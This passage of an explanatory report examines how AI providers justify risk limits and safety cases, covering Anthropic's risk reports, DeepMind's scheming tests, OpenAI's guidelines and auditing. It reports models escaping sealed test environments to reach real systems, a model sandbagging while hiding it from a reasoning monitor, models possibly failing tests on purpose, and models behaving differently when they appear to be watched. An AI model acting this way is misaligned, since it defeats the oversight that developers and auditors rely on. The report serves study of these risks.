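A provider may also identify the right risks but examine them in too few settings. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, found that biological evaluations have largely focused on ordinary public releases. Providers have paid less consistent attention to "trusted access" programmes, which can change the risk considerably if they give selected users a version with fewer safeguards.

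### Why nobody can prove the list complete

To prove that a list of risks is complete, a provider would have to show that no other serious risk exists. Each method above yields a list of the hazards it found, with no record of the ones it missed. Adding a final item called "everything else" would not help, just as the category of "novel" attacks did not help in the last section.

A provider can sometimes estimate how many hazards its search missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a pond by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Similarly, suppose one team lists 20 hazards, and a second team, working separately, lists 15, of which 12 are also on the first team's list. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all hazards, the total is 15 / 0.6 = 25. Together the teams found 23,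 so about two are missing.

The estimate assumes that the teams worked independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find, and neither is likely. Both teams will spot the obvious hazards, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. Two teams who read the same papers may also miss the same hazards. The estimate also doesn't show how serious the two missing hazards are. It is more useful when the two lists barely overlap, because that means the search is far from complete.

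A deeper doubt is whether anyone can list the harms from general-purpose models. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Khutsishvili (2025), in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, argues that this definition comes from legal and actuarial traditions in which people can foresee harms and assign probabilities to them. The harm from a general-purpose model depends heavily on the institutions and people around it, which the provider doesn't control and often can't predict.

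At most, a provider can reasonably claim that its search for risks was adequate. It could say that it used several methods, that different people applied them, that later rounds found little new, and that it has a procedure for adding risks it discovers after release. A reviewer can test this claim by spending a week looking for a serious risk the provider missed.

### Three ways to defend a limit

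The Code leaves each provider to set its own acceptance criteria and justify them. The hypothetical provider could defend its 5% limit in three ways, and each one depends on a different assumption. (All the figures for this provider are invented.)

An absolute limit fixes the amount or probability of harm that the provider will accept, regardless of what anyone else does. The case that Buhl and colleagues sketched uses an absolute limit, a chance below one in ten million per year of an event that kills 1,000 people. To turn a limit on harm into a limit on the success rate of attacks, the provider has to estimate how often people will attempt them. Suppose it expects 200 attempts a year and $500,000 of damage from each success. A 5% success rate would then mean ten successful attacks and $5 million of damage a year, and the provider would have to argue that this damage is tolerable given the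 model's benefits.

This approach assumes that the provider can estimate the harm well enough to compare it with the limit. If there were 2,000 attempts instead of 200, the same 5% would mean $50 million of damage. Estimates are much less reliable for catastrophes, which have no track record. Perhaps for this reason, companies tend to give a size of harm without a probability. xAI's framework refers to "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages" from misuse, and OpenAI's counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Neither sets a limit until the company also states how high a probability of such an event it will accept, since the probability is never exactly zero.

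The second approach, which is usual in Britain, is to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable. A company has to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose checking users' identities would cost the provider $400,000 a year and cut the success rate from 5% to 3%. That would prevent four attacks and $2 million of damage, so the provider would have to do it and could no longer defend a 5% rate. The provider could reasonably postpone a further measure that cost $3 million and prevented $100,000 of damage.

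Rough estimates are often good enough for this method. The identity check would still pay for itself if the provider had overestimated the damage fivefold. But the method assumes that the provider has looked hard for measures and estimated their costs fairly, when it has an obvious reason to exaggerate the cost of anything that annoys its customers. The method also assumes that the product should exist. The cost test alone would let a product go ahead even if the lowest practicable risk were still very high, so British regulators usually combine it with a limit on risk that no company may exceed. The AI Act's wording for high-risk systems, "as far as technically feasible", doesn't mention cost, so it may turn out to be stricter.

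### Safe compared with what?

The third way to defend the limit is to compare the model with a baseline. Suppose amateurs who use internet search and existing models already succeed in 4% of their attempts. The provider could argue that a limit of 5% allows only one extra success in every hundred attempts. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, call this difference *marginal risk* and consider it sensible to measure in general. Marginal risk is usually easier to estimate than absolute risk because it doesn't require working out the overall probability of a catastrophe. European transport regulation similarly requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

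The comparison assumes that the baseline is acceptable. A provider could use human performance, the state of the world at some earlier date, its own previous model or a competitor's model as the baseline. If amateurs succeeded in only 1% of attempts with the tools available in 2023, the same model adds four percentage points to that baseline instead of one.

Williams and colleagues worry most about the use of competitors as a baseline. They found that at least six of the 13 organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred to this comparison, explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI, for example, said it could adjust its own requirements if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, provided the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It promised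 to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the other developer.

Strict safeguards on one model may achieve little if anyone can already get dangerous help from another. But, as Williams and colleagues point out, it is hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline relax its safety measures because more passengers had died on a competitor's flights. The company would also need to know how capable the competing model is and how well it is safeguarded, when it can have trouble assessing its own model. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while it was still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Even if both models are equally dangerous, the total risk may rise, because harm from bad mental health advice grows with the number of people who receive it, and a malicious user might combine two models with different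 strengths.

Small increases can also add up. Suppose a company may release a model that raises amateur attackers' success rate by up to one percentage point over the best model already available. After five releases by five companies, the rate could go from 4% to 9%, even though each company passed its own test. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, would prevent this drift.

Competition can affect a company's whole policy as well as its individual limits. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic mainly justified its February 2026 rewrite of its safety policy by arguing that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do, and that Anthropic would fall behind if it slowed down. This argument may well be true, but it explains why a company might have to accept a risk and does not show that the risk is low.

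### How 12 companies' frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, studied what companies commit to in their safety frameworks. They published the study in December 2025 and have since revised it. It covers the 12 companies that had published a framework, as they had promised to do at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

They scored each framework against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment, and governance. A criterion that the company never mentions scores 0%, a bare acknowledgement 10%, and a partial treatment 25%, with higher scores up to 100%. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a commitment such as "we will". One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored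 governance, and two more reviewed all 780 scores.

Anthropic came top with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. (The results section still gives 51%, apparently left over from the earlier version. The difference comes from the best achievable score for risk analysis, which appears as 39% in one place and 28% in another.)

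The companies scored worse on the two choices in this section than they did overall. On finding previously unknown kinds of risk, eight companies scored 0% and the other four scored 10%. On defining how much risk they would accept, Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Most of the others scored below 10%. Meta did best because it describes the outcomes it wants to prevent for each type of risk. No company combined a severity with a probability, and almost none showed signs of asking outsiders or the public how much risk would be acceptable.

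These scores measure what the companies wrote in their frameworks, and a company may do more in practice. For instance, Anthropic described open-ended testing in a 2022 research paper, but the study gave no credit for work outside the frameworks. A score can also overstate the quality of a company's commitments, because Stelling and colleagues checked only whether each commitment was present. A company could earn a good score for a clear threshold that it had set much too high. The study also discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

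Some of the frameworks have changed since the study, which scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy rather than the February 2026 version that replaced it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which used evidence up to June 2026, found that the leading companies had published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index's reviewers also said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds. Without such commitments, a threshold is less useful as an acceptance criterion, because reaching it may not trigger any specific action.

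### Value judgements that look technical

Readers can recognise limits and risk lists as decisions. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that providers also make dozens of smaller value judgements that look technical, such as when to stop testing and what counts as a conclusive result. Under the Code, providers largely decide which of these choices to disclose and how fully to justify them. She argues that outsiders can't contest a choice until they know it was made.

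Martino Lena's main example comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September. Some questions in the card's biology tests are so close to dangerous topics that Astra refuses to answer them, so the tests can't show whether it could have answered correctly. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes. Lena regards this as a choice to risk overestimating a dangerous ability rather than missing it. She thinks the choice is defensible but complains that the card doesn't distinguish it from a technical one.

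The card bears her out on the facts, though OpenAI was more open than her summary might suggest. It explained that it wanted "a conservative upper bound on performance", and it published the scores both ways for all four tests of whether a model could help a novice:

| Test | OpenAI's threshold | Refusals count as failures | Refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
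| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Crediting Astra for questions it declined changes the result of one test, which covers tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. If Astra was asked each of the test's 60 questions once, it got 38 right and received credit for another 16 that it declined. It would have needed to know the answers to ten of those 16 to reach the threshold. Leaving out the 16 gives 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold, so OpenAI's reading seems fair. That reading also made OpenAI more cautious, since the company concluded that Astra was above the threshold on three of the four tests and applied its stronger safeguards for biology.

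OpenAI could have avoided some of this ambiguity by reporting results from a version of the model trained to be helpful without refusing, as it did for its tests of more advanced biological abilities. So part of what looks like a value judgement here comes from the choice of method.

Another of Martino Lena's examples is harder to resolve this way. OpenAI found that monitoring Astra through its written reasoning had become less reliable. When researchers told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the spoiled answers, compared with nearly 100% for the previous model. OpenAI released Astra anyway and treated the model's good behaviour as the main safeguard. Measuring the detection rate more precisely could not establish how much loss of oversight is acceptable.

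### Would a list of decisions help?

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life, from identifying risks to monitoring after release, where value judgements are unavoidable. Providers would have to say what they decided at each point and on what principle. The regulator would not prescribe the decision or set a standard for the reasons. It could compare providers, notice which ones were consistently unusual, and ask them why.

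Such a list would certainly make decisions easier to see, but it is less clear that it would improve the reasons for them. Cohere named the risks it excluded and gave its reason, yet Stelling and colleagues scored its explanation at 10% or less. A provider could fill in every entry on the AI Office's list with "we took a conservative approach", much as the Nimrod safety case team filled in its hazard log.

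But critics can examine a decision that a provider discloses. *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the online forum LessWrong, used OpenAI's disclosure to argue that the few large jumps in Astra's biology scores were probably artefacts of how OpenAI had counted refusals. OpenAI had said much the same itself, but nobody outside the company could have made the point if it had published only the adjusted scores. Companies that expect this kind of scrutiny may think harder about their reasons, though nobody has tested whether they do.

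The proposal would probably work better if providers also had to name the main alternative they rejected and report how it would have changed the result, as OpenAI did with its two sets of scores, because they couldn't do that with a stock phrase. The list of decisions would still have the same weakness as a list of risks, since the AI Office couldn't know that it was complete, and providers might think they needn't explain any decision that wasn't on it.

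Providers can also be compared only if their results are comparable, and in biology they often aren't. GovAI found that the methods, baselines and reporting formats of biological evaluations differ from one provider to another. Even within OpenAI's card, three of the four thresholds represent roughly the 80th percentile of a group of experts, while the fourth is the score for always giving the experts' most common answer. One of the groups had only 12 people, so its threshold depends mostly on how well the best three or so happened to do. Another company might compare its model with the average expert, or with novices using the internet, and report a similar-looking figure that has a different meaning.

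GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model helps with biological tasks, and wants each capability threshold tied to a specified response. The AI Office could then see if, for example, one company allows twice as much help to novices as another before adding safeguards. It would need its own judgment of how much help is acceptable in order to object, and Martino Lena's proposal deliberately leaves that judgment to providers.

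## What have AI companies written so far?

AI companies' safety frameworks are mostly promises about how the companies will handle future models. For instance, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that the frameworks set conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards are not good enough. A safety case or compliance case has to argue that a particular model's safeguards are good enough. Anthropic has published several documents that attempt this. Google DeepMind has promised to write safety cases, and OpenAI has published guidelines for writing and reviewing them.

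The same questions apply to all three companies. What is the main claim, and can a reader follow the reasoning from the evidence to it? Did the company answer objections? Which models and dates does the document cover, and did any decision depend on it?

### Anthropic's first risk report

On 28 October 2025 Anthropic published a report on whether its own models might cause a disaster by acting against the company's intentions. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the models the company had deployed by that summer posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of substantially contributing to a later catastrophe in this way. This wording is closer to Haddon-Cave's "reasonable confirmation" than to the claim that a system is safe. It also allows the report to describe the remaining risk.

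The report was practice, because Anthropic's policy at the time promised an "affirmative case" about misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) only for future models that crossed a capability threshold. No release depended on the report, so its writers had less reason to slant their conclusions, but it also can't show how the company would behave if a report's conclusion threatened a release.

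Anthropic published two reviews alongside the report, one by two of its own researchers and one by METR. Anthropic (2025) explains that it redacted text that could help people misuse its models, and text that would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify it. METR and the internal reviewers read the unredacted report and commented on whether the redactions were appropriate. The public still has to take the redacted passages on trust, but at least people who didn't write the report have read them.

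Most of the evidence dates from before 20 August, when the main draft went out for review, so it was about ten weeks old at publication. That is a long delay for a company that releases a new model every few months, though it would be short for an oil platform.

### A policy that requires reports

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) made risk reports compulsory under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The company committed to publishing a report every three to six months that explains how its models' capabilities, the ways they could cause harm and its safeguards fit together, and that assesses the overall risk.

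The version current in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has separate rules for what a report contains, how staff approve it, what they may redact, and how the company selects outside reviewers and gives them access. An earlier amendment addressed the problem that a company can choose a friendly reviewer. According to Anthropic's change log, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review since April, and it must also approve the company's choice of reviewer. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company and help choose its board.

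GovAI thinks risk reports are valuable and hopes other companies will adopt them, but points out that they still largely rely on self-reporting. Anthropic can also rewrite the policy, as it did when it moved to version 3.0.

### How Anthropic argues that sabotage is unlikely

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on the model Claude Opus 4.6 comes closest to the structured arguments in the research literature. Sabotage here means that a model deliberately uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by planting a flaw in code it writes. A bug caused by carelessness would not count.

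Its first three numbered claims work roughly as follows:

1. Before looking at this model, one would expect it not to have dangerous hidden goals. Earlier models gave the company no strong reason to expect them, training does not particularly reward them, and researchers who try to build misaligned models on purpose find it hard to make the misalignment coherent or subtle.
2. Tests before release support this expectation. They found no consistent dangerous goals, only misbehaviour limited to certain contexts, and little sign that training had taught the model to look good on the tests.
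3. The model could not have undermined those tests, because it is not reliable enough at complex tasks. Anthropic also discusses here how often the model recognises that it is in a test.

The third claim addresses a doubt that the hypothetical provider also faced, that a model may recognise tests and behave differently during them. Anthropic treats this as a separate claim with its own evidence, so a reviewer can challenge it directly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, reused this structure in its chapter on sabotage, with almost the same headings.

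The first claim relies on experience with earlier models, which the company presumably judged by similar methods. If those methods miss a problem, they could have missed it in both the earlier models and the new one, and the first two claims would fail together. The third claim gets weaker as models improve, because it depends on the model being bad at something its developer is trying to make it good at.

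Visible reasoning can still be insufficient. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that another part of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

### A correction after three days

On 7 April Anthropic published a separate report, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had released only to selected organisations. Three days later the company added a list of corrections. One clarified that its red team, staff who deliberately try to defeat a safeguard, had attacked one key component of the system that monitors the model's behaviour, not the whole system.

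The original wording presented Anthropic's evidence about one component as evidence about the whole system. A monitoring system might have one part that flags suspicious behaviour and another that alerts a person. A red team that attacks only the first part could find it excellent even if every alert goes to a mailbox nobody reads.

In another correction, the company narrowed some passages that had seemed to cover all future alignment risks, limiting them to failures similar to those it had found in Mythos Preview. Both corrections made the report claim less. A changelog that records such changes is useful because readers can see which steps in the argument the writers had overstated.

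### The August 2026 report

The second report under the policy came out on 14 August 2026 and is 186 pages long. It covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Its argument about misalignment is more formal than its arguments about the other two topics.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The change is small, but it was awkward for the company, and a report that can reach only one conclusion is not worth much. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the report for security specialists, found that Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence than in February. Anthropic's best tests of research tasks had become too easy to distinguish one strong model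 from another.

Labels like "low" are hard to dispute because someone who thinks the chance of a catastrophe is one in a thousand and someone who thinks it is one in a million might both call it low. The label becomes testable only when the writer attaches a number to it, or at least says what evidence would move it to the next level.

The most serious disclosure concerns Anthropic's classifiers, automatic filters that block answers that could help somebody make a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these filters did not run on conversations with the company's contractors from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with this protection, until April 2026. The February report came out during this period, before Anthropic had noticed the gap. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic retroactively revised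 its rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

This means that a reader of the February report who relied on the filters was relying on something that was partly switched off, though it does not mean that any contractor asked for help with a weapon. Checking the logic of the argument would not have revealed the problem, so somebody had to check whether the filters were on.

Anthropic also disclosed lapses in how it handled its own models. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a section-by-section commentary by thezvi, covers several of them. In one, agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. In another, training exposed a good deal of a model's written reasoning to grading. Monitors read this reasoning for signs of trouble, and a model graded on it may learn to make it look harmless. A company trying only to win its case would probably have left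 these episodes out, so their inclusion is some evidence that a risk report can be more candid than a document that has to prove safety.

thezvi also discusses a section that is harder to test, on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a leading AI company. If those benefits count towards whether a risk is acceptable, part of the argument depends on what the world would be like without Anthropic, which no test of a model can settle.

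A decision about whether to pause depended on this report. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said that no pause on its most capable models would be required if the safeguards in the report were followed. That conclusion depends mostly on the condition being met, so after the lapse with the contractor filters, a reviewer would want to know how the company will confirm that its safeguards are running.

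### Google DeepMind's commitment

Google DeepMind promised safety cases earlier and more explicitly than its competitors. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra safeguards. The February 2025 version defines a safety case as an assessable argument that the company has reduced the severe risks from such a model to an acceptable level. The company said it would make the model generally available only after an internal governance body had found the case adequate, and would keep reviewing the case afterwards.

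In September 2025 the company extended safety case reviews to some models used only internally. Wide internal use can also be dangerous once a model's ability at AI research crosses a critical level, so the company must review a safety case first. This partly addresses the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases start too late, although the argument still begins with a trained model.

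On paper, Google DeepMind's commitment is stronger than Anthropic's in one respect, because it makes a launch depend on the safety case, while Anthropic's reports mostly follow a calendar. But outsiders can review the case only if the company publishes it. The safety reports that Google releases with its models, such as the one for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, mainly address whether a model has reached a critical level, which determines whether the company needs a safety case. The reasoning in the case itself would come afterwards.

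Google DeepMind researchers have published the argument for one kind of case. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues consider *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues a goal its developer did not intend. They argue that a model could cause severe harm this way only if it could get around oversight and reason well about its own situation. They built five tests of the first ability and eleven of the second, and found that none of the leading models of the time showed worrying levels of either. They argue that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming.

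The claim is specific, and the reasoning is short enough to challenge. For instance, a model might fail the tests deliberately. A weak model is unlikely to do this, because it would need a fair amount of situational awareness to know that failing was in its interest. A strong model might, and its failure would look the same as a weak model's. The argument is therefore most convincing for weak models, which need it least, and a company couldn't simply reuse the 2025 results for a model released in 2026. This is a research paper, so it also doesn't record anyone approving or delaying a launch because of it.

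### OpenAI's two documents

In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it introduced as an explanation of how its practices align with California's law and the EU's Code of Practice (OpenAI, 2026). The framework covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and that California's law defines as frontier models or the EU treats as carrying systemic risk. It also covers some internal uses, where the danger is that a model gets around the company's oversight.

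This document is closer in subject to a compliance case than anything Anthropic or Google DeepMind has published, but it covers the whole company, so it can't argue that a particular model's risks are acceptable, as a Model Report must. Anthropic's risk reports do argue about particular models, but their conclusions are about risk, and readers would have to work out for themselves whether the company had met Article 55.

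OpenAI's second document, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that it is difficult to make such cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody planned.

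OpenAI wants the argument unusually early, while it can still change or stop the training. A Model Report is due only before release, and most of Anthropic's evidence concerns models it has already trained.

### A dissent, a reply and three vetoes

OpenAI's guidelines are also the most specific about review. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure in order:

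1. The team responsible for the training run writes the safety case.
2. A member of another team writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent assessment of the risk.
3. The training team replies to the dissent.
4. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
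5. Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, can see the case. Auditors get enough access to check whether what it contains is true.
6. If somebody discovers a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company immediately activates a plan, prepared in advance, to pause every training run the problem affects.

The written dissent is probably the best idea here. Barrett and colleagues recommended that staff who did not work on a case should challenge it, and OpenAI requires someone to put that challenge in writing every time. An engineer with doubts about a colleague's project may keep quiet to avoid seeming disloyal, but an engineer assigned to find fault would fail at the task by keeping quiet. The dissent also leaves a record, so after an accident an investigator could see whether anyone had raised the problem and what the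 team had replied.

An assigned critic can still do the job badly, especially with little time or knowledge of the project. The critic also can't stop the run, so if the team replies poorly, it is up to the senior reviewers to notice.

Individual vetoes help with that. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three reviewers independently has a 40% chance of spotting a serious flaw. They would stop the run 35% of the time if stopping it took a majority, and 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³) if any one of them could stop it. Real reviewers who read the same document and work for the same chief executive are unlikely to be independent. Reviewers may also fail to use their power to object. QinetiQ could have objected to the Nimrod safety case but signed it off without reading it.

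OpenAI also makes the senior leader in charge of a run directly responsible for the run's safety case and for the response to any incident, and takes this into account in performance reviews. This should make leaders read the case, but it could also make them slower to admit that something has gone wrong, which is one reason the auditors' access matters.

卜 reports that OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice and expected to revise them within weeks. OpenAI calls them initial guidelines and is working on a framework to codify them. So a team that skipped the dissent this autumn would have departed from a recommended practice, which is easier to excuse than breaking a rule.

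The table compares the main documents.

| Document | Main claim | Is the reasoning visible? | How are objections handled? | What depended on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report by Bowman and colleagues, October 2025 | Very low but not negligible risk from misaligned models | Yes, with redactions | Two reviews published with it | Nothing; it was practice |
| Anthropic's report, February 2026 | Very low risk of sabotage, with separate ratings for other dangers | Yes, as numbered claims | One claim answers a doubt about another; METR reviewed a part | A regular report under company policy |
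| Anthropic's report, August 2026 | Low risk from misalignment, with separate ratings for other dangers | Yes, most formally for misalignment | The company discloses several of its own lapses | No pause, provided the safeguards are followed |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | A promise to show that severe risks are acceptable | In a research paper on scheming | An internal body reviews each case | The launch of a model that reaches a critical level |
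| OpenAI's guidelines, September 2026 | None; they explain how to write a case | Not applicable | A written dissent and a reply | Whether a training run may start or continue |

### How a case goes out of date

A safety case describes a system at one moment. Its argument can fail if the company later changes the model or customers find new uses for it. It can also fail if the model stays the same but someone discovers that an assumption was wrong from the start.

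Most of the rules so far rely at least partly on fixed schedules, such as reviews of British oil platforms every five years and Anthropic's reports every few months. A fixed date is hard to avoid, but a case that becomes false the day after publication can stand for months before its next scheduled review.

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, proposes connecting the argument to measurements that continue after release. The idea comes from self-driving cars. A *safety performance indicator* is a measurement with a limit, attached to a particular claim in the case. If the measurement crosses the limit, the claim may be false, and people must review it and every claim that depends on it. Cârlan and colleagues combine these indicators with arguments in a form that software can check. The software could detect, for example, that the case cites tests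 of one version of a model while customers are using another. They demonstrated the system on the cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues.

The hypothetical provider from the last two sections could use such an indicator. Its absolute limit rested on an estimate of 200 attempted attacks and $5 million of damage a year. Its staff already monitor use, so they could count the attempts. Suppose they find 300 in the first six months. At that rate, there would be 600 attempts and $15 million of damage in a year. The model is no worse than it was at release, so the original tests would give the same result, but the argument for the limit no longer holds. The provider now has to argue that $15 million of damage a year is acceptable, or cut the attacks' success rate to about 1.7% to bring the damage back to $5 million.

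Without the indicator, the provider might not have learned this until its next scheduled review or a news report. An indicator is of little use unless someone acts on it, and OpenAI's plan to pause training covers that step.

Cârlan and colleagues call the updating semi-automated, because software can find the claims an alarm affects but people still have to decide what to do about them. They also say that getting the first version of the argument right still matters most, particularly for severe risks. With a catastrophic risk, there might be no clear measurement showing that a claim was false until the catastrophe happened.

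Indicators can also mislead. Suppose a company counts how often its bioweapon filters block an answer, and the count for one group of users is zero. That group may have asked for nothing dangerous, or the filters may be off, as they were for Anthropic's contractors. To tell which, the company would need a second indicator that shows whether the filters work. It would have to send a few harmless test requests that the filters should block, and raise an alarm if an answer comes back.

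### Test machines that were connected to the internet

In July 2026, Anthropic found another false assumption, this time about its test environment. Companies measure how well a model can hack by having it attack computers set up for the purpose. These tests are acceptable because the environment is sealed off, so the model can't reach anyone else's computers.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed (Fortune, 2026). *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet from inside a test environment supplied by another organisation, or while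 interacting with one, and then gained unauthorised access to real systems. The systems belonged to three different organisations.

An assumption like this is easy to overlook when writing a case. In the notation described earlier, "the test network has no internet connection" would probably go into a context box, next to the name of the model and the date. Reviewers look for weak inferences between claims and tend to treat the context as settled. This assumption also described another organisation's equipment, so Anthropic's staff couldn't be sure of it just by knowing their own systems well.

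Spot checks would probably have missed the three incidents. If each occurred in a single run, a random sample of 1,000 of the 141,000 runs would have had only about a 2% chance of including any of them. An automatic alarm on every connection from a test machine to an outside address would have taken less work and covered every run.

Anthropic published its findings nine days after OpenAI's disclosure and encouraged other companies to search their own records. An accident at a competitor prompted Anthropic's search, and a company could write this kind of trigger into its case. When another developer reports that an assumption has failed, the company would check whether its own case makes the same assumption. Periodic reports can miss recent events. The August risk report covers the period up to 15 July, six days before OpenAI's disclosure.

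## Can an outside auditor test such a document?

An outside auditor can test part of a compliance case by reading it. Testing the rest requires access to records, staff or models, which the provider usually controls. METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report and has since examined several more Anthropic documents, with different access each time. Its reviews are the best public evidence of how much an auditor can test.

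### Five checks

The table runs roughly from the easiest check to the hardest.

| Check | What the auditor needs | What the auditor can conclude without it |
|---|---|---|
| Are the required parts there? | The document, and the rule that lists the parts | Nothing |
| Does each claim trace to evidence? | The unredacted document and the material it cites | Only that a citation exists |
| Is the evidence genuine and complete? | Raw logs, the model, and staff who can explain both | That the results would support the claim if they are accurate |
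| Does the inference hold? | The full argument, and enough expertise to challenge it | Which of the visible steps are weak |
| Did the company leave out anything important? | Staff, internal records, and freedom to look for things nobody mentioned | Which publicly known risks and objections are missing |

Anyone can check a published report for missing parts, and software could do much of the checking. For example, the contents list of Anthropic's August 2026 report includes eight numbered claims about misalignment and a section on limitations. One of the claims is "Threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the company considered the right ways for things to go wrong. A reader can confirm in a minute that the claim is in the report, but checking whether it is true could take months.

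Tracing claims to evidence takes longer. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic used a survey of its staff's use of the model to support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report in May, with access to some of the company's non-public material, and found that the survey summary counted one missing answer as a "no". The sample was small, so one answer mattered more than in a large survey. Someone with only the summary could hardly have noticed this.

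### Is the evidence genuine, and is all of it there?

Evidence can be incomplete without anyone hiding anything. In July, Anthropic searched its test runs and found three break-ins to real systems. The company explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across that set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

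An auditor who asked for the transcripts in July would therefore have received an incomplete set from people who believed it was complete. To catch this, the auditor would have had to ask how the company compiled the set and check the transcripts against a separate record, such as the bills for the computers that ran the tests.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is some evidence that the search works, but one that catches only 47% of such incidents would find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The search's designers also knew what the four incidents looked like. An auditor would want people, or another company's model, to recheck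 a sample that includes some transcripts the first scan did not flag.

An auditor with access to the model may still be unable to set an upper limit on its abilities by testing. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release, using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. METR wanted a quick upper limit on the model's abilities but could not get one. The model solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tried, and METR concluded that it would need to build more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. It still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but that judgement relied on trends in earlier models and a little extra information from Anthropic.

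A model may also respond differently to an auditor than to a customer. In August the non-profit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, an article in Scientific American. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious with people who appeared to work at AI companies. This is a problem for an auditor who works on a company's own systems with an employee's access, because the model might respond as it would to an employee.

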